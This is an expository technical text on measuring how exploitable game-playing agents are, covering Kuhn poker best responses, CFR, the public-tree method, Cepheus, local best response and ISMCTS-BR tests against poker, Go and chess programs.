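Kuhn poker is small enough to do the whole calculation by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes 1 chip and receives one card. The first player can check or bet 1 chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player can check, which leads to a showdown, or bet 1 chip. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. The winner gains 1 chip from the other player, or 2 if somebody called a bet.

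The tested agent acts second and has the following policy.

| Agent's card | Facing a bet | After a check |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Folds | Bets one time in three |
| Queen | Folds | Checks |
| King | Calls | Bets |

This agent follows the second player's equilibrium policy except that it never calls a bet with a queen, whereas the equilibrium policy calls one time in three.

When the attacker holds a queen, the agent is equally likely to hold a jack or a king. If the attacker bets, it wins 1 chip against a jack and loses 2 against a king, an average of −1/2. If it checks, the agent bets with every king and a third of its jacks, so the attacker faces a bet two-thirds of the time. The agent holds a king in three quarters of those cases, so calling wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, an average of −1. Folding also loses 1 chip. In the remaining third of cases, the agent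 checks a jack and the attacker wins 1 chip. Checking is therefore worth $\frac{1}{3} - \frac{2}{3} = -\frac{1}{3}$.

The same reasoning gives the values for the other cards.

| Attacker's card | Value of betting | Value of checking | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/2 | −1 | Bet |
| Queen | −1/2 | −1/3 | Check, then call or fold |
| King | 1 | 7/6 | Check, then call |

Each value of checking assumes that the attacker makes the best choice if the agent then bets. The attacker does better by checking a king because the agent folds either possible hand to a bet but sometimes bluffs with a jack after a check.

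The attacker receives each card a third of the time, so the best response earns

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(-\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3} + \frac{7}{6}\right) = \frac{1}{9}$$

chips per hand. The first player's game value is −1/18. The agent's exploitability in this seat is therefore $\frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{18} = \frac{1}{6}$ of a chip per hand.

A match against an equilibrium player would reveal none of this. The first player in Kuhn poker has one equilibrium policy for each number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3. The player bets with a jack with probability $\alpha$ and with a king with probability $3\alpha$, and always checks a queen. After checking and facing a bet, the player folds a jack, calls with a king, and calls with a queen with probability $\alpha + \frac{1}{3}$. Against the tested agent, this player averages $-1 + \frac{\alpha}{2}$ with a jack, $-\frac{1}{3}$ with a queen and $\frac{7}{6} -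 \frac{\alpha}{2}$ with a king. The $\alpha$ terms cancel, so every equilibrium player averages −1/18 over the three cards, exactly what it would earn against a perfect opponent.

The reason is that calling and folding with a queen have the same expected value against the equilibrium player. That player bets three kings for every jack, so calling with a queen wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of −1, the same as folding. A flaw that only shifts probability between tied actions therefore does not lower the agent's average winnings against that opponent. If $\alpha$ is 0, the equilibrium player never bets first, so playing against it would not reveal even an agent that folded every king to a bet.

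The best response bets every jack where the $\alpha = 0$ policy checks, and no other difference between them affects the result. Betting raises the value of a jack from −1 to −1/2. Since the attacker holds a jack in a third of hands, this accounts for the whole loss of a sixth of a chip.

CFR finds the same attack less directly. In the first iteration, the attacker chooses uniformly at random everywhere. With a jack, betting is worth −0.5. Checking is worth −1.25, because an agent with a queen checks and wins 1 chip, while an agent with a king bets and the attacker, which calls half the time, loses 1.5 chips on average. Choosing evenly between the two actions earns −0.875, so betting has a regret of +0.375 and checking −0.375. Weighting these by the one-in-three chance of being dealt a jack gives +0.125 and −0.125. From the second iteration on, the attacker always bets its jacks.

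The king takes longer.

| Iteration | Chance of betting a jack | Chance of betting a queen | Chance of betting a king | Attacker's winnings per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/18 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 7/72 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |

In iteration 1, an attacker that checks a king still folds half the time when the agent bets, so checking appears to be worth 11/12, slightly less than the 1 it gets from betting. In iteration 2, the attacker therefore bets every king. By then it has learned to call with a king, which raises the value of checking to 7/6, but its accumulated regrets don't reflect this until after another iteration. Backward induction avoids this mistake because it decides whether to call before it calculates the value of checking.

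From iteration 4 onwards, CFR's current policy is an exact best response. The average policy still includes the three poor early policies, whose combined shortfall is 7/24 of a chip. After $T$ iterations, the average therefore falls short by $\frac{7}{24T}$ chips per hand, or about 0.003 after 100 iterations.

### When regret minimisation is still needed

The one-pass method requires the tester to know exactly how the agent will behave at every point in the tree. In Kuhn poker, a small mistake about the agent's behaviour can reverse the best attack. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent calls a bet with a queen. The attacker should bet every jack and check every king if $q$ is below 1/3, and do the opposite if $q$ is above 1/3. An attacker that expects the agent to fold every queen, when it actually calls with every queen, loses 7/18 of a chip per hand instead of winning 1/9.

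Such probabilities are hard to estimate from play. An observer can't simply count the opponent's choices at each decision point, because the opponent's private cards determine which decision point it has reached (*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, 2025). According to the same paper, existing methods fail to model even unchanging opponents accurately in small two-player games.

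An attacker built on an uncertain estimate therefore has reason to hedge. One way is to use a restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows the estimate with some fixed probability and otherwise plays as well as it can against the attacker. Because the opponent's free play depends on the attacker's policy, the tester has to solve for an equilibrium again, and CFR is a natural way to do it.

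The same calculation helps if the attacker must limit its own losses. A frozen agent can't exploit the attacker's weaknesses, but they matter if the attacker will go on to play other opponents or if the agent may change during the match. The best response in the Kuhn example bets only with jacks, so an opponent that knew this would call every bet with a queen or a king. With this and other adjustments, it would win half a chip per hand, compared with the 1/18 of a chip it could win from an equilibrium player.

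Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use both CFR and the one-pass method to control this risk. Their program observes an opponent, builds a cautious model of how that opponent deviates from equilibrium, and runs 400 iterations of CFR+ to produce a hedged strategy. It then computes an exact best response to that strategy over the full game tree to find how much the strategy could lose to a worst-case opponent. The program plays the strategy only if this loss is within a set limit. An error in the opponent model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but can't push its expected loss above the limit.

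In Leduc poker, Li and Huang tested hedged responses against an opponent with strong deviations spread over many decision points. A response that gave equal weight to the model and to free play captured 46% of the gain available to a full best response, with only 6% of the best response's exploitability. Switching at random between an equilibrium policy and a best response works much less well. In their comparison, this mixture had an exploitability of 2.04, against 0.15 for their method, even though both used the same estimates. Whenever the mixture plays the best response, it has all of that response's weaknesses.

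CFR is also useful when the attacker can search only a few moves ahead and relies on a learned value function for the rest of the game. The usual value functions assume that both sides play an equilibrium beyond the search depth. The agent's policy is then frozen only down to that depth, and the values there depend on the attacker's own policy.

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý give a small example. An attacker secretly chooses heads or tails, and the opponent then guesses which. The attacker loses 2 points if the opponent correctly guesses heads, 1 if it correctly guesses tails, and nothing if it guesses wrong. Suppose the search stops before the guess and assumes that the opponent will guess as well as possible given the attacker's probabilities. The attacker then loses 2 by always choosing heads and 1 by always choosing tails, but only 2/3 on average by choosing heads a third of the time. A single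 backward pass that picks one action at each decision can't find this mixture, so the program has to iterate. If the search used the real agent's guesses instead, one pass would be enough again. Against an agent that always guessed heads, for example, the attacker would always choose tails and lose nothing.

Finally, a tester may want to retrain the agent after each attack and then attack it again. Each attack is still a one-player problem, but the sequence of attacks may never converge. Suppose retraining changes only how often the Kuhn agent calls with a queen. The first attacker bets every jack and no kings, so the retrained agent calls with every queen. The next attacker bets every king and no jacks, so the agent goes back to folding every queen, and the cycle repeats. Averaging the agent's two policies produces an agent that calls half the time, which lowers its exploitability from 1/6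 to 1/36. But the equilibrium is to call a third of the time, and this cycle never reaches it.

Schmid shows that the same failure occurs in simple matrix games and describes two methods that avoid it. In fictitious play, each side responds to the average of the other's past policies instead of the latest one. This converges in two-player zero-sum games, though the number of iterations can grow exponentially. Double oracle methods keep a set of the policies found so far, solve the smaller game in which players may choose only from that set, and then expand the set with a best response to the solution. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* uses a version of this loop for large games. Finding each new best response is a single-agent problem, but deciding which mixture of earlier policies it should respond to requires solving a game, which regret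 minimisation can do.

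## How large a game can be tested exactly, and what did such tests find?

Backward induction finds the exact worst case for a frozen agent, but it must visit every state of the game. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em has about $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ states, so a computer examining three billion a second would need about ten years for one test. Researchers had therefore judged programs for the full game mainly by tournament results. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues cut the computation to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72, while keeping the answer exact apart from rounding errors.

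### The public-tree method

Most of the saving comes from walking a smaller tree, the public tree, whose nodes are public states. A public state is everything both players can see, which in poker means the betting and the public cards. The public tree has one branch for all deals of the private cards, where the full game tree has a separate branch for each. Kuhn poker has six deals and nine betting situations (endings included), so its public tree has nine states instead of 54.

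On the way down the public tree, the program carries a list that gives, for each hand the agent might hold, the probability that the agent would have played as it has so far. On the way back up, it carries a second list that gives the value of the position for each hand the attacker might hold. Where the attacker acts, the program keeps the largest value for each hand from the lists for the different actions. Where the agent acts, or where public cards appear, it adds the lists.

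The Kuhn agent from the previous section folds a jack or a queen to a bet and calls with a king. After the attacker bets, the agent's list for jack, queen and king is (1, 1, 0) if it folds and (0, 0, 1) if it calls. The table adds up the attacker's winnings over the cards the agent could hold.

| Attacker's card | Agent folds | Agent calls | Total | Value of betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1/2 |
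| Queen | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| King | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The last column halves the total because the agent is equally likely to hold either of the two remaining cards. The values match those in the previous section, but visiting each ending once now covers all three of the attacker's cards.

In hold'em, a list can have 1,326 entries. The public-tree walk looks up the agent's action probabilities once, while the conventional walk repeats the lookup for each hand the attacker might hold. Each lookup is slow when the strategy fills many gigabytes of disk. Johanson and colleagues estimate that avoiding the repeated lookups alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

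They also sped up the showdowns. Once all the public cards are out, each player can hold any of 1,081 hands, so checking every pair takes more than a million comparisons. But the payoff depends only on whose hand is stronger, so the program sorts the hands once for each set of public cards and works up from the weakest. For each of the attacker's hands, it needs only the total probability that the agent holds a weaker hand and the total probability that it holds a stronger one. These totals change little from one hand to the next.

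The agent can't hold a card that the attacker has, so the program corrects the totals. It subtracts the agent's hands that contain the attacker's first card and those that contain the second, then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. The work now grows roughly in proportion to the number of hands instead of its square, and the evaluation runs 7.7 times faster. Other games may allow similar shortcuts. In some negotiations, for example, only the private information about the agreed outcome affects the payoff.

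Merging equivalent suits makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The program examines one deal from each group of deals that differ only in the names of the suits, then multiplies the result by the size of the group. This is valid only if the agent plays every deal in a group the same way. A solver that stores one entry per group always does, but a neural network may not, in which case the tester would have to search the full tree.

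Finally, the program splits the tree where the first three public cards appear. Seven betting sequences lead to that point, each with 1,755 possible sets of three cards after merging equivalent suits, which gives 12,285 subgames for each seat. Each subgame takes about four and a half minutes, and they can run in parallel because they are independent.

### What the first tests found

Johanson and colleagues began with some trivial players. Against a perfect opponent, always folding loses 750 mbb/h, always calling loses 1,163, and always raising loses 3,698. For comparison, professional players reckon that a strong player should aim to win at least 50.

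They then tested seven entries from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the cooperation of the developers. The competition's top-ranked program was Rockhopper.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
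| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Four programs lost to Rockhopper by less than 10 mbb/h, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/h. Rockhopper was more exploitable than three programs that finished below it, though its lead over one of them was within the margin of error. A perfect opponent would have won 40% as much from the top-ranked program as from a player that folds every hand.

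PULPO's developers had not aimed for low exploitability. The agent never randomises, which made it easier to exploit but helped it against weak opponents. It won the competition's other event, which rewarded total winnings against all entrants.

These figures assume an attacker that knows the agent's entire strategy. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent without this knowledge would be unlikely to win even the 135 mbb/h available against the least exploitable program. A tournament opponent can learn only from the hands it has played, a limit that doesn't apply to an attacker with a copy of the program.

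### Overfitting to the simplified game

Most of these programs came from solving an abstraction, a smaller version of poker that merges similar hands. Earlier work on a toy game had shown that a finer abstraction can produce a far more exploitable strategy. The exact tests showed no sign of this in limit hold'em. With each of four ways of grouping hands, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies, although the gains diminished as the abstractions grew.

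Johanson and colleagues saved strategies at intervals during CFR runs that lasted billions of iterations, and tested each one in the full game. Exploitability there fell quickly at first, then rose slowly and steadily. In the abstract game it kept falling, as the theory guarantees, so a developer who measured only the abstract game would have kept running the solver past its best strategy. They describe this as a form of overfitting, as when a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

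Solving a slightly inaccurate version of the game could even produce a less exploitable strategy. When the solver used a version that gave the winner of each hand 4% more than the real game does, exploitability in the real game fell from 267 to 261 mbb/h. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the change may mask some of the errors that the abstraction introduces, but they don't have a firm explanation.

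A later program, Hyperborean 2011, had an exploitability of 106 mbb/h. In 2012, the same group used an algorithm called CFR-BR on the same abstraction to look for the abstract strategy that was least exploitable in the real game, and reached 37 mbb/h. About two thirds of Hyperborean's exploitability therefore came from minimising exploitability in the abstract game, which led to overfitting, rather than from the coarseness of the abstraction.

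### Cepheus

The remaining step was to solve the game without grouping any hands except those made equivalent by swapping suits. Bowling, Burch and colleagues did this with CFR+ to produce Cepheus, which they first announced in January 2015 and describe in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). The regrets and strategy would have filled 262 terabytes, so they compressed them to under 11 terabytes and spread them over the disks of 200 computers. The run took 68.5 days and used 900 processor-years of computation. The exploitability of Cepheus, measured with the public-tree method, was 0.986 mbb/h.

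Bowling and colleagues had set 1 mbb/h as the threshold for calling the game essentially solved. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so 95% confidence of detecting a loss over that lifetime requires a loss of about

$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.001$$

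big blinds per hand, or 1 mbb/h. Even a perfect attacker would have about a one-in-twenty chance of being behind Cepheus at the end.

Computing a best response to each half of Cepheus's strategy also shows that the dealer's seat, the better of the two, is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h. The gap between those bounds is Cepheus's NashConv.

Cepheus plays almost perfectly, so Bowling and colleagues could compare exact tests with matches against it. They played a million deals between Cepheus and each older program, using every deal twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck.

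| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than the 2008 one, but a worst-case opponent could win 65% more from it than from the 2008 program. Its developers had solved the abstraction in separate fragments, which allowed finer detail and improved its match results but gave no guarantee about exploitability. The match results also did not show a clear difference between CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011, even though Hyperborean was almost three times as exploitable. An ordinary match of 100,000 hands would have been little help, because its 95% confidence interval is 31 mbb/h, wider than any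 of the losses in the table.

### Exact tests for learned agents

Cepheus and its predecessors stored their strategies as tables. To test a neural network, the tester first builds such a table by running the network at every information set, as in *NashDreamer* (2026), and then computes best responses over the full game tree. The result is exact for the policy in that table.

For years, few researchers had code that could run exact tests on anything larger than toy games such as Leduc poker, which has 288 information sets. In 2025, Rudolph and colleagues released code for five much larger games. One is a version of Liar's Dice in which players each roll two five-sided dice in secret and take turns bidding on the combined roll. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which neither player sees the other's moves. In the "abrupt"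 versions, a player who tries to take an occupied cell loses the turn.

The largest of the five games, abrupt dark hex on a 3 × 3 board, has 27 million information sets and 29 billion states. A test takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. In Liar's Dice the bids are public, so the code can work through the public states much as the poker method does. In the other four games the moves are hidden, so walking a public tree would save little. For these games, the code instead describes each policy by the probabilities of a player's own sequences of actions, which takes far less memory than the full tree. It computes payoffs as needed instead of storing them, and divides the work among processors after the first two moves, which have 81 possible combinations.

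Rudolph and colleagues could therefore test the results of 7,000 training runs, and they found that general-purpose reinforcement learning did at least as well as methods designed for games with hidden information. The limit has moved little since. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) could still test abrupt dark hex exactly only up to the 3 × 3 board on a reasonable budget.

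The agent's speed matters as well as the size of the game. An agent that needs a millisecond per decision and answers one query at a time would take about eight hours to cover abrupt dark hex, and more than 400 years to cover limit hold'em, even with suits merged. Bowling and colleagues could not compute the exploitability of PsOpti4, a program from 2003, because it played too slowly.

### Why no-limit poker is out of reach

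In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to all they have left. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counted the decision points in the versions used by the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table compares two of them with the smaller games. For the poker games listed below Leduc, the counts are before merging suits.

| Game | Information sets | Exact test |
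|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 288 | Yes |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6 million | Yes, in under two minutes |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 16 million | Yes, in under two minutes |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3 × 3 | 27 million | Yes, in under two minutes |
| Limit hold'em | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ | Yes, in 76 processor-days |
| No-limit hold'em, \$1–\$2 blinds, \$400 each | $1.4 \times 10^{48}$ | No |
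| No-limit hold'em, \$50–\$100 blinds, \$20,000 each | $6.4 \times 10^{161}$ | No |

Merging suits reduces the last figure only to $2.8 \times 10^{160}$. Solving that game with ordinary CFR would take about $10^{138}$ yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

The public-tree method doesn't help because it saves work on the cards, and nearly all of the growth comes from the betting. Limit hold'em has only 6,378 betting sequences that lead to a decision, while the larger no-limit game has about $10^{151}$, each a separate branch of the public tree. Both no-limit games in the table give each player 200 big blinds, so they differ only in how finely players can choose bet sizes.

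Johanson counted these situations in two days by grouping betting histories that leave the players with the same legal options. A best-response calculation can't use that shortcut, because the agent may play differently depending on the earlier betting, and its own earlier bets also give information about its cards. A tester also can't safely ignore unusual bet sizes, because an attacker may profit from a program's guesses about sizes that its abstraction leaves out. This is true even though Johanson sees little benefit in distinguishing a \$99 bet from a \$101 bet when a player has \$20,000.

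Exact tests are still possible on reduced versions of no-limit poker. Johanson proposed a two-round game with a 20-card deck and \$20 for each player. It has about 3 billion information sets, few enough for an ordinary computer to run both an exact test and a CFR solution. Researchers can also test part of the real game. Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, solved one of the published endgames from Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em. The endgame has 36 million states, and 1,000 iterations took 14 seconds on one graphics processor. They then measured the remaining exploitability with an exact best response and found it was 10.8 chips.

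An endgame with 36 million states covers only a few dozen betting situations, because there are roughly a million possible pairs of hands once all the public cards are out. An exact result for such an endgame therefore doesn't cover bets outside that small set, or mistakes the agent made earlier in the hand. For complete no-limit agents, testers can get only lower bounds from weaker attackers, such as local best response, which looks only a short way ahead.

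## How is the worst-case opponent approximated when the game is too large?

When an exact best response is out of reach, a tester can build the strongest attacker available, play it against the frozen agent and measure how much it wins. No legal policy earns more against the agent than a best response does. For any attacker $\tau$ with a policy for each seat, this means

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[u_1(\tau_1, \sigma_2) + u_2(\sigma_1, \tau_2)\right] \le \text{expl}(\sigma)$$

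The left-hand side is the attacker's average winnings when it plays each seat half the time. This average is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability however the attacker chooses its moves, even if it follows a crude rule or uses a wrong model of the agent.

The attacker must play legally. It may know the agent's policy, but not the agent's cards or the outcomes of the agent's random choices. Its winnings must be measured over hands actually played, because its own forecast of them can be too high.

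A failed attack gives no upper bound on how much a program can lose. In *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested a no-limit hold'em program called Full Cards, which distinguishes every hand but considers only four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Their attacker, using the same four options, lost 536 mbb/h to it, though an exact best response limited to those options would have won 90. When the attacker could also use other bet sizes, it won 2,403. A tester who had stopped after the first result would have seen no sign of the weakness.

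### Local best response

The attacker in that test was local best response (LBR), which Lisý and Bowling designed for no-limit poker. LBR works out each move as it comes up instead of preparing a strategy in advance.

LBR tracks the probability of each hand the agent might hold. At the start, every hand that doesn't include one of the attacker's own cards is equally likely. Each time the agent acts, LBR multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the agent would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and LBR can apply it exactly because hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands.

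LBR then deals out every possible set of remaining public cards to find $w$, its chance of winning a showdown against that list. If the pot holds $P$ chips and calling costs $c$, the value of calling, compared with folding, is

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

For a raise of $b$ chips on top of the call, LBR looks up how often each of the agent's hands would fold. Let $f$ be the total probability of a fold, and $w'$ the chance of beating the hands that stay in. Then

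$$U(b) = fP + (1-f)\left[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\right]$$

LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above zero. Both formulas assume that nobody bets again after the agent's reply.

The Kuhn poker agent from an earlier section illustrates the drawback of this assumption. It acts second and folds a jack or a queen to a bet. After a check, it always bets with a king and bets with a jack a third of the time. The table gives values in chips per hand, including the ante.

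| Attacker's card | Betting | Checking, LBR's estimate | Checking, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/2 | 0 | −1/3 |
| King | 1 | 1 | 7/6 |

LBR values betting correctly, because the agent's reply ends the hand. It overestimates the value of checking with a queen, because it leaves out the agent's possible bet, but it still makes the right choice. With a king, it leaves out the extra chip it could win by checking when the agent bluffs, so it gives betting and checking the same value. If LBR breaks the tie by betting, it wins 1/18 of a chip per hand, while the best response wins 1/9. LBR's gain over the game value of −1/18 is two thirds of the agent's exploitability in that seat.

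In a longer game, the same short-sightedness makes LBR bet too early. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a player that always calls, with 200 big blinds each. The best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if its hand is more likely to win than lose, and earns about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, even with cards still to come, and earned only 34. When Lisý and Bowling restricted it to checking or calling in the first two rounds, it earned 49.

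### What it found in competition programs

In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, less than 24 mbb/h separated the top three no-limit programs in their matches against each other. Lisý and Bowling invited all three teams to take part in their test, and the developers of Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third, were able to do so in time. Lisý and Bowling also tested two older programs from the University of Alberta. The table shows how much each program lost to LBR, in mbb/h.

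| LBR's options | Rounds in which LBR uses them | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All four | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | All four | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

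All four programs lost more than 3,000 mbb/h in LBR's best setting, over four times the 750 mbb/h that a player loses by folding every hand. The margins of error are at most about 160 mbb/h, so luck can't explain losses of this size.

LBR won less from both Hyperborean programs when it could use 56 bet sizes in every round than when it could only fold or call. An exact best response could never do worse with more options, because it could ignore the extra ones. But LBR may choose a bet that looks good early in the hand and make the opponent fold before it makes a bigger mistake later. A tester therefore has to run LBR with several settings and keep the largest result.

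The settings also affect comparisons between agents. Slumbot lost more than Act1 in three of the four rows, but only about a third as much as Act1 when LBR could use all 56 bet sizes throughout. Lisý and Bowling suggest a program that does substantially better against LBR is probably closer to equilibrium. That seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but two lower bounds can't prove which program is more exploitable.

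LBR can also help locate the source of a weakness, because its options are adjustable. All these programs came from solving abstractions. Schmid attributes their losses to the translation of bet sizes that the abstraction leaves out, but Lisý and Bowling's results suggest that the main cause is the grouping of similar hands. When LBR used only bet sizes that Hyperborean 2014 had planned for, so that nothing needed translating, it still won 4,789 mbb/h. Adding unfamiliar sizes gave it no advantage. Translation does explain the losses of Full Cards, which groups no hands. LBR needed only a handful of unfamiliar sizes to win 1,849 mbb/h from it.

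### A program it could not beat

LBR had no such success against DeepStack, a program that doesn't rely on a stored strategy. Each time DeepStack has to act, it runs CFR on a small tree of upcoming moves and uses neural networks to estimate what would happen beyond that tree (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). It starts each calculation from the actual cards and bets, so it never has to translate an unfamiliar bet. In matches against 33 professional players, DeepStack won 492 mbb/h over 44,852 hands.

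DeepStack computes its strategy during play, but a tester can treat the policy as frozen because the same situation always produces the same probabilities. Each calculation also covers every hand DeepStack could hold, which is the information LBR needs.

| LBR's options against DeepStack | LBR's result (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | −428 ± 87 |
| Four options, last two rounds | −383 ± 219 |
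| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes, second round only | −602 ± 214 |

The last setting targets the second round because DeepStack relies most on its networks there. Moravčík and colleagues also varied the bets that DeepStack itself considers, and LBR lost to every version.

These results are much better than those of the competition programs, and the unfamiliar bet sizes that beat Full Cards did not work on DeepStack. But they don't put any limit on DeepStack's exploitability. With four options, LBR lost 383 mbb/h to DeepStack. It lost more to Full Cards with the same options, 536 mbb/h, even though Full Cards was exploitable within those options. Moravčík and colleagues write that the tests don't prove DeepStack flawless, and that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

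LBR's results can also vary widely for learned agents. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) used LBR to test a neural network trained to play a four-option version of no-limit poker. According to *Approximate Exploitability*, the results ranged from a loss of 867 mbb/h to a win of 46 mbb/h, depending on which bets LBR could make.

### Training an attacker with search

A more general approach is to train an attacker against the agent. The poker benchmark *OpenHoldem* (2020), which also offers LBR, trains the attacker by deep reinforcement learning and estimates exploitability from its matches against the agent. *Approximate Exploitability* adds search, in a method called ISMCTS-BR (information set Monte Carlo tree search best response). This method keeps LBR's exact list of hidden hands, but it searches more than one move ahead and uses a neural network instead of assuming that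 betting stops.

When the attacker has to act, the program simulates many continuations of the game. It begins each simulation by drawing a hidden hand for the agent from the exact list. It plays the agent's turns using the agent's own policy. On the attacker's turns, it favours actions that have done well so far but also tries ones it has rarely explored. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the network estimates the attacker's chances, and the program uses this estimate to update every decision along the path. The attacker then chooses its real move according to how often the program tried each one in the simulations.

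The program stores these results by information set rather than by the hand it drew, because otherwise the attacker would learn to play as if it could see the agent's cards. After each game, the program trains the network to predict the result and the search's choices, so later searches start from better estimates.

The search also needs to draw hidden hands in proportion to their true probabilities. Earlier versions ignored what the agent's actions reveal about its cards. They worked against weak agents, but would not converge to an exact best response however long they ran.

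*Approximate Exploitability* first tested the method in games where the exact best response is known. Goofspiel is a card game of simultaneous bids, and Scotland Yard is a board game in which detectives chase a hidden player. The table shows ISMCTS-BR's winnings as a share of what an exact best response wins.

| Game | Against random play | Against CFR+ stopped after 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|
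| Leduc poker | 98% | |
| Goofspiel, 4 to 6 cards | 95–97% | 95.7–99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, four small maps | 96–99% | 94.9–99.9% |
| Limit hold'em | 90% | |

In limit hold'em, an exact best response wins 4,400 mbb/h from a player that acts at random. Against the same player, ISMCTS-BR won 3,980 mbb/h and LBR won 2,845. LBR did slightly better than ISMCTS-BR only against a player that always calls, which is exactly how LBR assumes its opponent will play.

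All these agents have large weaknesses. The CFR+ strategies were deliberately left unfinished so that they would have weaknesses to find. When CFR+ ran for more iterations, ISMCTS-BR still came close to the exact figure in absolute terms, but the percentages became erratic because the exact figure was nearly zero. These tests therefore provide little evidence of how reliably the method finds a small or rare flaw in a strong agent.

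A tester can use training time as a rough measure of how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a CFR+ strategy stopped after seven iterations is about as exploitable as always folding (1.01 compared with 1), but ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to exploit the CFR+ strategy.

### The Slumbot results

ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/h from Slumbot with four betting options in every round. In the 2016 tests, LBR had won 522 or 763 mbb/h when it chose its own moves in every round, and about 4,000 when it could only check or call in the first two rounds. *Approximate Exploitability* presents this as evidence that a general method can win more than LBR unless LBR is given poker-specific adjustments.

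However, the two tests used different versions of Slumbot. The ISMCTS-BR test used a reconstruction, which combined Slumbot's 2016 data files with newer code and a configuration that its developer, Eric Jackson, thought was the best match. Milec and colleagues later obtained the same version, and Jackson confirmed that it wasn't the one LBR had faced in 2016. With four options, LBR won 1,388 ± 150 mbb/h against this version. Restricting LBR to calling in the first two rounds no longer helped.

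The two methods performed about equally well on the same version of Slumbot, so the gap between 1,259 and 4,020 is not a fair measure of them. *Approximate Exploitability* gives no margin of error for its figure, so the small difference on that version may be noise. ISMCTS-BR needed no poker heuristic, but it needed far more computation. Both attackers found serious weaknesses, since each won more than an opponent would lose by folding every hand.

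### Results in Go and chess

Go and chess have no hidden information, so ISMCTS-BR becomes an ordinary tree search with a model of the opponent. *Approximate Exploitability* tested two Go agents trained in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, which differed in how they learned to predict the winner. The standard agent won 23% of its games against the variant, but the attacker beat the standard agent in about 20% of games and the variant in about 40%. Direct matches would therefore have favoured the agent that was easier to attack.

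The attacker then did much better with a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. AlphaZero searches before each move, and a shorter search makes it weaker. The attacker first trained against an agent limited to one simulated continuation per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. This raised its success rate to around 90%. The earlier results of 20% and 40% were far below what a better-trained attacker could achieve, which leaves some doubt about which of the two agents was more exploitable.

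In the Go tests, the attacker's simulations had the agent follow its network's first suggestion, because running AlphaZero's full search in every simulation would have been too slow. The results are still valid lower bounds because the attacker played its actual games against the full agent.

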